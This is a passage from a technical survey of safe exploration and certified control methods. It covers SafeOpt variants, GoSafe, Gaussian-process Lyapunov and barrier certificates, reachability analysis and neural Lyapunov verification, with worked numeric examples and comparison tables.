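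Losalka and Scarlett prove a bound on cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best safe score over all trials. For common kernels such as the squared-exponential, the average shortfall per trial tends to zero. SafeOpt has no such guarantee because it may have to test many poor settings to expand the certified set. In a simulated two-drug trial of about 80 rounds and an artificial problem of about 120, M-SafeOpt made no unsafe tests and its average shortfall kept falling. The version of SafeOpt for several safety functions kept testing poor settings near the safe boundary. But when the goal was to find the best dose for every x, SafeOpt also identified good doses, so M-SafeOpt's advantage was mainly in the quality of the trials along the way.

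M-SafeOpt requires a much stronger assumption about the seed set, namely that s = 0 is safe for every x in the search. The user has to check this, because a zero dose of one drug does not make a high dose of another safe. If the assumption holds, the safe doses for each x form a single interval starting from a known safe point. M-SafeOpt can then find the global safe optimum because it never has to cross an unsafe gap.

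### Crossing an unsafe gap

Without such structure, the choice of the next test does not help the search cross a gap. SafeOpt, StageOpt, GoOSE and the information-theoretic rule test only certified points, and a valid Lipschitz certificate cannot extend past the nearest unsafe point. A GP's lower limit could in principle certify a point beyond a gap, for instance if the kernel is periodic, but this is rare with ordinary kernels because the band widens with distance from the data.

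In controller tuning, two very different sets of values can both keep a robot stable while the values between them do not. But a bad controller usually takes time to cause a failure. An unstable drone first begins to sway, so someone watching could restore the old controller before it crashes. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of intervention into an algorithm.

GoSafe certifies pairs, each consisting of a controller and a state from which that controller keeps the system safe. It works in three stages:

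1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state until it can neither expand the certified set nor improve the best controller.
2. It expands the set of certified pairs by starting trials from other states. This shows which controllers can serve as backups, and from where.
3. It tries uncertified controllers from states that have a certified backup, and monitors the state throughout. If the state reaches the border of the region that the backups cover, GoSafe switches to a backup.

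If a trial in the third stage ends without a switch, GoSafe adds the new pair to the certified set and returns to the first stage from there. If it has to switch, it records the attempt and may repeat it after the backup region has grown. A controller that would have crashed the robot may thus run for part of a trial without breaking any safety limit.

Using the same kind of confidence band as SafeOpt, Baumann and colleagues prove that all safety limits hold throughout every trial with probability at least 1 − δ. GoSafe also finds the global optimum, up to the chosen precision, if the robot's motion under the best controller stays inside the region that the backups can eventually cover. An excellent controller that first swings the robot far outside that region would trigger the switch to a backup every time, so GoSafe would never accept it.

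Besides a kernel and a norm bound, the proof requires that the safety functions be Lipschitz in the state, that GoSafe can observe the state continuously, and that the same controller and starting state always produce the same motion. The last assumption is why one successful trial is enough to certify a new pair of controller and starting state. On a real robot, gusts or wear could make the next trial go differently.

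GoSafe also has to explore a grid of states, which takes many trials. On a real pendulum, it used 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, consider exploring such a grid infeasible for all but the simplest systems and cite a view that more than three state variables are already challenging. A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint.

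GoSafeOpt therefore leaves out the second stage. During each ordinary SafeOpt trial, it records the states the system passes through and stores the current controller as a backup for them. If a controller was safe from the start of a trial, it is also safe when restarted from any state along the way, because the system will continue on the same path. The algorithm collects these backups without extra trials, however many state variables there are.

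Sukhija and colleagues measure the state at fixed intervals instead of continuously, but the user must supply a limit on how far the state can move between measurements. A joint that turns at up to 5 radians per second, measured 50 times a second, can move up to 0.1 radians between measurements. Each safety limit must also apply to every moment separately, as a minimum distance from an obstacle does. A limit on the total energy used in a trial does not meet this requirement, because a trial that uses both controllers could exceed it even if each controller would stay within it on its own.

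### When certificates expire

All these algorithms assume that a safe setting will stay safe. If safety depends on a condition the user can observe, such as room temperature, the GP can include that condition, called the context, as another input. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) write in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* that the existing theory treats each context as a separate search with its own seed set. The algorithm must also encounter a context often to find a near-optimal setting for it.

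This doesn't work for gradual wear, because a moment in time never recurs. Li and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how much each function can change from one step to the next. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, widens every old interval by this limit at each step before combining it with the new one, and subtracts it again when certifying points.

On the eleven-point grid, suppose that the seed's lower limit is 0.5, L is 2 and the function can change by up to 0.04 per step. If there are no new tests and the GP gives no better limit, the certificate for 0.3 expires after two steps, the one for 0.4 after seven and the one for the seed after twelve. TVSafeOpt stops if no certified points remain.

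In an artificial problem where the initial seed became unsafe, SafeOpt continued to treat it as safe. TVSafeOpt removed it in time, and its cumulative regret was 77.3% lower. In a simulation of gas compressors, TVSafeOpt's certified set contained far fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's but also covered less of the truly safe region. TVSafeOpt's safety theorem covers changing functions, but its guarantee of near-optimal results applies only while the functions stay constant.

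### Which method to use

SafeOpt and StageOpt are simpler but need more trials, so they can be the better choice when trials take little time or money. GoOSE or the information-theoretic rule is worth setting up when each trial takes a lot of either. All of these methods can be used with several safety functions, but StageOpt is more attractive if the scales of those functions differ greatly from the objective's.

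| Situation | Method | What the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap trials, connected safe region, one score for safety and performance | SafeOpt | A grid of settings |
| Cheap trials, several constraints or different kinds of measurement | StageOpt | Enough trials to finish expanding |
| Costly trials, or every poor trial matters | GoOSE | A suitable optimizer and a way to rank targets |
| Costly trials, continuous settings or uneven noise | Information-theoretic rule | A kernel good enough to certify without L |
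| One variable always increases the danger | M-SafeOpt | A safe zero level for all other settings, and two growth rates |
| Disconnected safe regions, up to about three state variables | GoSafe | A repeatable system and many trials |
| Disconnected safe regions, more state variables | GoSafeOpt | A repeatable system and a limit on movement between measurements |
| Safety changes over time | TVSafeOpt | A limit on the change per step |

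GoSafe and GoSafeOpt do not help when a trial cannot be interrupted, such as when a patient has already swallowed a drug. If the user then suspects that a better region lies beyond a gap, the only safe way to reach it is to include a point from that region in the seed set, based on evidence from outside the search that the point is safe.

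## Certifying a region of attraction for a fixed controller

GoSafe determined by trial which states a backup controller could take over from. Control engineers usually calculate a controller's region of attraction from a model. If the model is wrong, the computed region can include states from which the real machine would never recover. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that corrects the model with measurements. The method treats a state as safe if the controller can bring the system back from it. It starts from a small set of safe states, measures only inside the region certified so far and uses a GP to enlarge that region.

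### From the model's error to the change in V

Because the controller is fixed, the current state x determines how the system moves:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)

In this section, f is the engineer's model of the machine under its controller, and g is the model's unknown error. A GP predicts g from measurements, each of which is the observed rate of change of the state minus the rate that f predicts. As in SafeOpt's theory, g must have a bounded RKHS norm and the noise must be bounded.

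The user also supplies a Lyapunov function V. With one state variable, V changes at the rate V′(x)(f(x) + g(x)), where V′ is its slope. Only g is uncertain, so a GP for g with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives a GP for this rate, with

mean V′(x)(f(x) + μ(x)) and standard deviation |V′(x)|σ(x)

SafeOpt needs the lower edge of a band to stay above a threshold. Here the upper edge has to be below zero, so that V decreases even in the worst case the band allows:

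V′(x)(f(x) + μ(x)) + β|V′(x)|σ(x) < 0

With several state variables, V′ becomes a gradient and the GP predicts an error for each variable. β then grows faster, because every visit to a state gives several measurements.

Passing this test does not make a single state safe, because the system may move from there to a state where V increases. The algorithm therefore certifies a level set {x : V(x) ≤ c} only if every state in it passes, since the system cannot leave the set unless V increases.

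*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its certified set contains every state at which some permitted input makes V decrease in the worst case. This set need not be a level set, so the state could leave it while V is still decreasing. The proof sketch shows that V does not increase, which does not rule this out.

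### A grid with a margin

A computer cannot test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid with spacing τ and uses a Lipschitz constant L for V's rate of change to bound that rate between grid points. The upper edge of the band must therefore be below −Lτ at each grid point, rather than just below zero.

Take the earlier system whose state changes at the rate −x + x³, where the controller recovers from any start between −1 and 1. Let V = x², and suppose that the prediction is exactly right but the band still allows an error of 0.2|x| in either direction. The upper limit on V's rate of change is

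−2x² + 2x⁴ + 0.4x²

This is negative up to |x| = 0.894, so the uncertainty shrinks the region by about a tenth. The smallest valid constant between −1 and 1 is L = 4. With τ = 0.025, the margin Lτ is 0.1, and the check passes only for |x| between 0.261 and 0.855.

The margin barely changes the region's outer limit, but it excludes the states near the origin. V is flat at the origin, so its rate of change nearby does not fall below −0.1. At the origin the rate is zero, so the check fails there on any grid, however good the data. The seed set must therefore cover these states. In the example, the user must know before taking any measurements that V decreases at every state up to 0.261 except the origin.

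Taken literally, the theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues requires the inequality to hold at every grid point in the level set, including those near the origin, so it could never certify anything. The search has to skip the points in the seed set, as a variant in their appendix does.

The next table shows how the result depends on the data, which narrow the error band, and on the grid.

| Error band, as a multiple of the distance from 0 | Spacing τ | Check passes from | to |
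|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.372 | 0.601 |
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.261 | 0.855 |
| 0 (dynamics known exactly) | 0.025 | 0.230 | 0.973 |
| 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.079 | 0.891 |

More data moves the outer limit towards 1 but barely reduces the seed set that the user needs, while a grid ten times finer reduces the seed set but barely moves the outer limit. With an error band of 0.2|x| and a spacing of 0.08 or more, no grid point passes.

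No state in this example is more than τ/2 from a grid point, but the margin is Lτ rather than Lτ/2 because the grid point nearest to a state just inside the edge of a level set may lie just outside the set.

L = 4 is also smaller than a user could expect in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues calculate L from separate limits on f, g and V. Even with exact limits for f = −x and g = x³, their formula gives L = 12, and the check passes only from 0.548 to 0.707. The smallest L that is valid for all states between −1.5 and 1.5 is 21, and with that value no state passes. L is this large because the function is steep outside the region of attraction, but the same L sets the margin inside the region.

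Local Lipschitz constants avoid this problem. *GP3* (2020) computes them for a GP's mean function on a graphics processor, using a multi-resolution grid. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still lists the conservatism of Lipschitz bounds and grids, and the need for a seed set, as practical bottlenecks of this approach.

### Growing the level set

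After each measurement, the algorithm uses binary search to find the largest c whose level set passes the check. The search is quick because every level set inside a passing one also passes. If β comes from the formula of Srinivas and colleagues, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every set certified during the run lies inside the true region of attraction.

The algorithm then takes its next measurement at the state in the certified set where σ is largest. Suppose the user knows only the model f = −x and the seed set |x| ≤ 0.4. The kernel is 0.36xx′ times a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 0.5. With β = 2, the band on the error before any measurement is ±1.2|x|, which is too wide to certify anything beyond the seed set. σ is largest at the two ends of this set. A noise-free measurement at 0.4 gives an error of 0.064, and with the same margin of 0.1, all grid points from 0.4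 to 0.775 pass. The certified set does not grow yet, because the level sets of x² are symmetric and the check fails just beyond −0.4. The algorithm measures at −0.4 next, and the certified set grows to |x| ≤ 0.8.

In higher dimensions, measurements must cover the edge of a level set in many more directions, and the worst direction limits c. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest measuring only at states near the edge in order to take fewer measurements.

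They also prove that exploration is complete for the variant in their appendix, which certifies states with the Lipschitz rule. After enough measurements, the certified set contains everything that the rule could certify if the user knew V's rate of change to within ε. The number of measurements required has the same form as SafeOpt's t*, multiplied by the square of V's steepest slope, so it is no better for estimating how long an experiment will take.

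### The simulated pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated upside-down pendulum, 0.5 m long with a mass of 0.15 kg. A motor had to keep it upright but was too weak to bring it back once it leaned more than 30 degrees. The known model was a linear approximation that ignored friction and used a mass of only 0.10 kg. The mass error is dangerous because a motor that can just hold the real pendulum at 30 degrees could hold the lighter one at about 49.

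The team used a standard method, the linear-quadratic regulator, to design the controller for the wrong model. This method also supplies a quadratic V. The seed set contained angles up to 5 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second. The safe region computed from the wrong model was larger than the true one and included states from which the pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay entirely inside the true region. It was smaller than necessary, which the team attributes to the grid margin.

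The simulation shows that measurements from a small safe region can correct a model that overestimates safety. It doesn't test the theorem, because it set β to 2 and used Lipschitz constants that hold only with high probability. The seed set was also a rectangle of angles and speeds, whereas the theorem requires a level set of V. The results cover one pendulum and don't include a failure rate.

The kernel probably contributed to the good result. The team multiplied a linear kernel by a Matérn kernel, which makes the predicted error zero at the resting point and lets it grow with distance from there. A less suitable kernel can make a two-standard-deviation band very unreliable. When Tonini and colleagues modelled an exactly quadratic error, bands meant to cover 95% of values covered about 34% with kernels of the squared-exponential family and 74.5% with a Matérn kernel.

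### What the user has to supply

The method takes V as given, and with a poor V it can miss most of the region of attraction. Suppose that x changes at the rate −x + x² under the controller. The controller then recovers from every start below 1, even −100. With V = x², however, the largest level set that fits is |x| < 1, because the level sets are symmetric about 0 and starts at 1 or above don't recover. More data cannot enlarge this set. The V from a linear-quadratic design is convenient, but its elliptical level sets reflect the linear model and may fit the real region badly. Later methods adapt the controller or learn V.

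The user must also know the resting point exactly, because the theorem assumes that f and g are both zero there. If a steady wind adds 0.05 to the rate −x + x³, the system comes to rest at about 0.05 instead of 0, and V = x² increases as the state moves from 0 towards 0.05. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that one could then show only that the state stays bounded.

Their algorithm also assumes that some other controller can drive the system to the chosen state without leaving the certified set. Any controller can keep the system in the set if the certified one takes over at the edge, where V decreases, but not every state in the set can be reached. For example, a weak motor may be unable to bring a pendulum to a high speed at a particular angle, even though it could recover the pendulum from that state. The team suggests choosing only states that the system can reach safely.

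Finally, each data point requires the rate of change of the state, which most sensors do not measure. The user can estimate it from the difference between successive readings, but this magnifies the noise. If readings 0.01 seconds apart can each be wrong by 0.001, the estimated rate can be wrong by 0.2. A version that compares V at successive moments needs only the states. But V is a nonlinear function of the predicted state, so the prediction for V is no longer Gaussian and has to be approximated.

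### Staying inside without returning to rest

Sometimes it is enough that a machine never enters a dangerous state, whether or not it returns to rest. A barrier function b is positive inside a chosen set and zero on its edge. The set is safe if some permitted input always achieves

db/dt + γb ≥ 0

for a positive constant γ. This allows b to fall in the interior, but less and less quickly as the state approaches the edge, where it may not fall at all. Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, combined this condition with a GP. They test it on a grid, using the worst case within the confidence band and a margin for the states in between.

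A barrier region can be larger than a Lyapunov region because it does not have to be centred on the resting point. For a known system with two state variables, Wang and colleagues computed the best quadratic function of each kind. The areas calculated from their formulas are 4.25 for the barrier region and 2.58 for the Lyapunov region.

The barrier condition also avoids the difficulty near the origin. In the scalar example with an error band of 0.2|x|, the margin of Wang and colleagues is 0.15 for b = c − x², γ = 1 and the same grid. The condition then holds throughout |x| ≤ 0.83, including at the origin, where b is large. The learner still needs an initial safe region in which to collect data.

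Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, Wang and colleagues measure the most uncertain state in the certified set. While the drone flies there, their program changes its commands only as much as needed to keep the barrier condition satisfied. If a grid point satisfies the condition by a large margin, a wide neighbourhood around it does too, so the program saves computing time by using closely spaced points only where the margin is small.

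In a simulation, the drone weighed 1.4 times as much as the model assumed and flew in a constant wind. The learned barrier raised the permitted vertical speed at the centre of the flight space from about 0.4 to 1.3 metres per second, and the drone never left the certified region. The paper describes two standard deviations as 95.5% confidence, which is correct for one error at one state but not for the whole region.

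### Computing the safe region as a game

Reachability analysis needs neither a given V nor a given controller. The user specifies which states are forbidden, such as those below the floor, and how large the model's error can be at each state. The analysis then solves a game in which the controller tries to avoid the forbidden states and an imaginary opponent picks the worst possible errors. The solution gives each state a safety value, which is the clearance from the forbidden states that the controller can guarantee from there. States with a value of at least zero form the safe set. The same calculation gives the best action at each state, so the learner can take any action inside the set as long as the best action overrides its choice at the edge.

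*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) used a GP to bound the error. The same six researchers extended the work in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017), which criticizes region-of-attraction methods for covering only local stability and ignoring state constraints. For example, a controller might bring a drone back to its hovering point by a path that passes through the floor. A Lyapunov level set can rule this out only if it contains no forbidden states.

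The 2014 work also includes a check that Berkenkamp and colleagues' method lacks. During operation, the program compares each measured error with the GP's band. If a measurement comes too close to the edge of the band, the program shrinks the safe set to the states whose safety value is at least as high as the current state's. This can work even when the model is partly wrong, because the band only has to be correct along the edge of a set of states above a given safety value for the safe controller to hold the system inside that set.

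Akametalu and colleagues tried this on a real drone flying up and down between a floor and a ceiling. In one comparison, they deliberately gave the program an error limit ten times smaller than the one used before. Without the online check, the drone hit the ground twice. With it, the program immediately detected the mismatch, moved the drone back to the states it rated safest and avoided a collision. The measured errors were already outside the assumed limits, so no theorem guaranteed the drone's safety on this flight, and shrinking the safe set was the best available response.

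The safe set comes from a band of two standard deviations or, in the later version, from a band that holds with a chosen probability at each individual state. Fisac and colleagues recognize that this gives little assurance about the set's whole boundary. They propose calculating the probability that the band holds at many states at once, but the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 points. Their faster alternative checks only the current state, and they describe it as a useful heuristic without a global guarantee.

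In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how much wider the band has to be. They use no prior model of the machine and assume that its dynamics are a random draw from the GP. In an example with two state variables and one input, they drew 1,000 random functions that agreed with the data and measured how far each strayed from the prediction. For the band to contain the function at all 15,129 combinations of state and input on their grid, β had to be 4.26 for a probability of 50% and 5.63 for 99.9%. A formula that also covers the points between the grid values gave 5.48 and 8.02 for the same probabilities.

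Widening the band shrank the computed set less than one might expect, from 78.8% of the true safe set with β = 4.26 to 68.3% with β = 5.63. A method that used a single Lipschitz constant, calculated from the true dynamics, recovered 51.3%. The true function deviated by 4.41 standard deviations, more than the smallest β allowed. The set computed with that β still contained no unsafe states, because a band can fail at a state where the error does no harm.

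The kernel made a larger difference than β. In another example, Oh and colleagues computed safe sets from the same 50 noise-free measurements with different kernels. The squared-exponential kernel recovered 92.4% of the true set and a Matérn kernel 57.0%. Both sets were safe, but the team could confirm this only because they knew the true dynamics. If one kernel certifies a much larger region than another on a real machine, the user cannot tell from the regions alone whether that kernel fits better or is overconfident.

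## Improving the controller while the safe region grows

Each controller has its own region of attraction, and measurements can show how large that region is but cannot enlarge it. Suppose a system moves from state x to 1.2x + u in each step, and its motor can supply any action u between −0.2 and 0.2. A controller that uses at most half of this range can recover only from states between −0.5 and 0.5, because farther out the drift of 0.2x exceeds its maximum push of 0.1. A controller that uses the full range can recover from any state between −1 and 1. The state 0.8 can therefore never be certified as safe under the first controller, however much data is collected, but it might be under a better one.

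In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) let the controller change during learning. Their algorithm starts with a controller that works near the resting point, then uses the same measurements both to enlarge the certified region and to train the controller.

### One round of the algorithm

The GP takes a state x and an action u as its input and predicts the next state, μ(x, u), with a margin of βσ(x, u). An engineer's model supplies the prediction before any data come in. If the Lyapunov function V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, its value at the next state lies in the interval

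V(μ(x, u)) ± L_V βσ(x, u)

Let high(x, u) be the upper end of this interval. In the example, let V = x², so L_V = 2 between −1 and 1. At the state 0.8, V is 0.64. With u = −0.2, the predicted next state is 0.76, where V is 0.578. If the margin on the prediction is 0.02, high is 0.618, so V decreases even in the worst case. With u = −0.1, the predicted next state is 0.86 and V rises.

The algorithm collects all pairs of state and action that satisfy the decrease condition

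high(x, u) < V(x) − Lτ

As with a fixed controller, the margin Lτ covers the states between grid points. But L now depends on how sharply the controller reacts:

L = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V

Here L_f limits how fast the next state can change with the state and action, and L_π limits how fast the controller's action can change with the state. In the example L_f is 1.2, so L is 6.8 for a controller with L_π = 1 and 16.4 for one with L_π = 5. The second controller therefore needs a grid more than twice as fine. Even with L_π = 1 and exact knowledge of the dynamics, the state 0.8 fails the test at a grid spacing of 0.01. At a spacing of 0.001 it passes, even with the prediction margin of 0.02.

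Next, the algorithm chooses the controller and the level c together. It looks for the largest c for which some permitted controller satisfies the decrease condition at every grid point with V(x) ≤ c. The level set for that c becomes the certified region.

Experiments have to meet a looser condition. The algorithm may try any pair with V(x) ≤ c and high(x, u) ≤ c, even if V rises, because the system then lands inside the certified region, from which the current controller can bring it back. Suppose that c is 0.64 and the system is at 0.3. The action u = 0.2 pushes it outwards to a predicted state of 0.56, where V is 0.31. Even if the margin for this untried action is 0.1, high is 0.51, which is below c, so the experiment is safe.

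The algorithm tries the permitted state-action pair with the widest confidence interval for V, adds the result to the GP and begins the next round. On the way to that state, it falls back on the current controller's action whenever an exploratory action might carry the system out of the certified region.

### What the theorems promise

Under the safety theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region lies inside the true region of attraction of the current controller in every round, and every permitted experiment leaves the system in that region. The proof requires valid Lipschitz constants, a safe initial controller and a band that contains the true dynamics for all states and actions at once. Any model that provides such a band can be used in place of a GP.

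For exploration, Berkenkamp and colleagues compare their algorithm with an imaginary learner that starts from the same seed set. This learner can predict the Lyapunov function V at the next state to within ε for every state-action pair it has certified, and it always finds the best permitted controller. After enough measurements, the algorithm can safely try everything that the imaginary learner could. This theorem does require a GP and a bounded RKHS norm, and it uses Lipschitz constants to extend safety to new pairs, as SafeOpt does.

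The required number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's t*, but it counts pairs of states and actions instead of settings. It also grows with the number of state variables. The printed theorem divides by L_V², but the proof in the appendix multiplies by L_V². The proof is right because the interval for V widens in proportion to L_V. With L_V = 2, the number from the printed theorem is too small by a factor of about 16.

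### The version that ran

Choosing the best controller and level together is intractable, so the practical algorithm works in two steps. It first trains the controller by gradient descent to lower the predicted long-run cost, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition. It then fixes the controller and computes its largest certified level set. Safety depends on this second step because the penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

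This version certifies pairs directly from the GP's band and loses the exploration guarantee. It also restricts experiments to actions close to those of the current controller. Gradient descent changes the controller only a little at a time, so data about very different actions would rarely enlarge the safe region.

Berkenkamp and colleagues write that the practical version keeps its safety guarantee, but in the experiment they set β to 2. As they acknowledge, this gives a high probability that the Lyapunov function decreases at each state separately, rather than at all states jointly, so the theorem does not cover the experiment.

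The experiment used a simulated pendulum like the one used to test the fixed-controller method, with the same kinds of error in the engineer's model. The controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and the initial controller was the best one for the engineer's inaccurate model. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the new controller performed much better than the initial one.

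The experiment shows that the steps work together on a system with two state variables and one action. Berkenkamp and colleagues do not report a failure rate over repeated runs. They also do not separate the safe region's growth due to better data from its growth due to a better controller, which would require running the same experiment with the controller fixed.

### When an update shrinks the region

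Gradient descent can produce a controller whose certified region is smaller than the previous controller's. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the user can then go back to the previous controller, whose certificate still holds. The user has to save that controller with its Lyapunov function and level c, because c is valid only for the function it was computed for.

A program should also switch controllers only when the current state lies in the new controller's certified region, even if each controller is safe in its own region. Suppose the full-range controller in the example has brought the system to 0.8, and the program then switches to the cautious controller. The state moves to 0.86, then 0.93, then 1.02, where even the full motor can no longer bring it back.

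### Where the Lyapunov function comes from

The 2017 theorems assume V is given. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest total energy as a candidate for mechanical systems, but energy often falls too slowly to pass the test. For example, a hanging pendulum with friction loses almost no energy in a short step from a turning point, where its speed is zero, so the decrease can be smaller than the grid margin.

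Another candidate is the value function from reinforcement learning, which is the total future cost from a state under a given controller. If every state except the resting point has a positive cost, each step reduces the remaining total by that step's cost. This argument requires future costs to count in full. The experiment used a discounted value function, which can be finite even when the state grows without limit. For example, if the cost is x², the discount factor is 0.9 and the state grows by 5% per step, the discounted total is about 129x², which increases at every step. This function would fail the decrease test, so a discounted value function is a reasonable candidate but not a proof of stability.

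As with a fixed controller, a poor candidate can leave much of the true region uncertified, though it does not make a sound test unsafe. To address this, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, trained V to fit the region. They defined V as the squared length of a neural network's output and built each layer so that only a zero input gives a zero output. V is then zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights.

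Training starts from the largest level set that passes the decrease test. The computer simulates states just outside this set and labels them safe if they end up inside it after a fixed number of steps. It then adjusts V so that the level set includes the safe states and excludes the others, and repeats the test. A wrong label can give V a worse shape, but it cannot cause an unsafe state to be certified, because the test is run after V is adjusted.

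On a simulated pendulum, a network with three layers of 64 units certified most of the true safe region, more than either the ellipse from a linear design or a sixth-degree polynomial. The polynomial did badly because its method could not account for the motor's torque limit. Richards and colleagues do not guarantee that the certified set grows. It can shrink during training, usually because V stops decreasing at states near the resting point.

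Richards and colleagues assumed that they could simulate the true dynamics on a computer. On a real machine, safe exploration would forbid running the system from just outside the certified set. They therefore suggest using the GP's mean prediction to train V. One would still have to certify the result with the GP's confidence band.

### Training against a verifier

Later work mostly fits V and the controller at sampled states, searches for a state where V fails to decrease, adds this counterexample to the training data and trains again. A gradient search finds counterexamples quickly but cannot prove that none remain. For a proof, a verifier can divide the region into boxes, compute an upper bound on the change in V over each one, and split any box whose bound is not negative. These boxes replace the uniform grid and its single Lipschitz constant, and they are small only where necessary.

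Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, found that training on individual counterexamples produces Lyapunov functions that are slow to verify, because the bounds over whole boxes of states remain loose. They trained on these bounds instead and gave the verifier the boxes used in training. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, which has six state variables, this cut verification from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds. When the controller had to estimate the drone's state from sensor readings, the problem had eight variables and verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9.

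The certified region in the eight-variable problem had 164 times the volume of the previous one, but in eight dimensions this only requires it to be less than twice as wide in every direction. The new region filled about 0.1% of the box that Shi and colleagues examined. This is a respectable result, since an ellipsoid that just fits inside the box would fill only 1.6% of it.

Shi and colleagues worked in discrete time. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, worked in continuous time, where the verifier must also bound the slope of V. They trained V to approach 1 at the boundary of the region of attraction so that they could sample states on both sides of it. Their verifier took about four seconds for systems with two state variables, while an older solver, dReal, took between two minutes and eleven hours. Verification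 took 21 hours for a pole balancing on a cart, which has four state variables.

Li and colleagues could not certify anything for a full drone with twelve state variables. They sampled more than a million trajectories and all returned to the resting point, but a long gradient search found states where V did not decrease. The sampling is good evidence that failures are rare, at most about three in a million at 95% confidence for starting points drawn the same way, but it doesn't rule out a small region where the controller fails.

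In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use a network that makes V linear within each of many flat-sided pieces of the state space. A computer can then verify that V is positive by checking only the corners of each piece, and it can bound the decrease in V one piece at a time. They also prove that verifying such functions is co-NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every problem. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) obtained a different certificate, called contraction, for a drone model with ten state variables. It shows that any two motions of the system approach each other.

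| Work | System | State variables | Reported time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 49 seconds | Region of attraction |
| Shi and colleagues | The same, from sensor readings | 8 | 0.8 hours | Region of attraction |
| Li and colleagues | Pole on a cart | 4 | 21 hours | Entry into a small inner set |
| Li and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 58 hours | Only that the drone stays in a set |
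| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-joint arm with a neural controller | 4 | 53 minutes | Decrease of V in a box |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic in a network | 10 | 77 seconds | Decrease of V in a box |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Full drone | 10 | Under 10 minutes of training | Contraction in a box |

The number of state variables is a poor measure of difficulty. The epidemic model has more than twice as many as the arm, but its equations are simple, it has no controller, and its V needed only 107 pieces, compared with 3,010 for the arm. The times are not directly comparable, because Shi's and Li's teams report times for verification only, and Yarbrough's team reports averages over successful runs.

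If the proof shows only that V decreases inside a box, the system is guaranteed to return only when it starts in a level set of V that fits inside the box.

A quadratic Lyapunov function can certify a larger region than a neural network. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) compared five kinds of network with a plain quadratic function on two systems with two state variables. Once a function had passed on the training region, they checked rings around that region, without retraining, until one failed. For a pendulum, the best kind of network certified an average area of 821, compared with 324 for the quadratic. For a vehicle following a circular path, the quadratic certified the larger area, 56 compared with 24. The quadratic is also simpler to set up, so it is worth trying first.

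### Known and learned dynamics

All the systems in the table have known dynamics. The verifier proves that V decreases for the equations the user entered, so the proof does not cover a machine that behaves differently. If the real next state can differ from the predicted one by up to e, V must fall by more than L_V e in the model to guarantee a decrease on the real machine. At the state 0.8 in the running example, V falls by 0.062 and L_V is 2, so the certificate holds for errors of up to 0.031. The 2017 algorithm includes this allowance as L_V βσ and reduces it by collecting data.

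Using a learned model without such an allowance doesn't solve the problem. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces a drone's equations with a neural network trained to imitate them. A proof then applies to the network, and someone would still have to bound the network's error before relying on the proof for the drone.

Methods that do learn the dynamics have been tested on smaller systems. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a pendulum with two state variables. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) derives a controller and a Lyapunov function from data for a system with three state variables, an iron ball held up by a magnet, and verifies with dReal that the Lyapunov conditions hold. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proposes finding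 the largest safe region and the most accurate model together, because each depends on the other.

A user whose equations have a small, bounded error can use one of the faster verifiers and require V to fall by an extra L_V e. If the error is large or unknown, the user needs to take measurements safely, which is slower and has not yet been demonstrated at the sizes in the table.

### When noise never dies out

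The 2017 theorems allow noise in the measurements but assume that the same state and action always lead to the same next state. A drone in gusty wind violates this assumption. Suppose a controlled system moves from x to 0.5x + w, where the disturbance w can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. V = x² is zero at the resting point, and the next gust raises it. V is certain to decrease only when x is farther than 0.2 from the resting point. More data would narrow the GP's band around the average motion but would not reduce the gusts, so no amount of data can certify convergence to a point.

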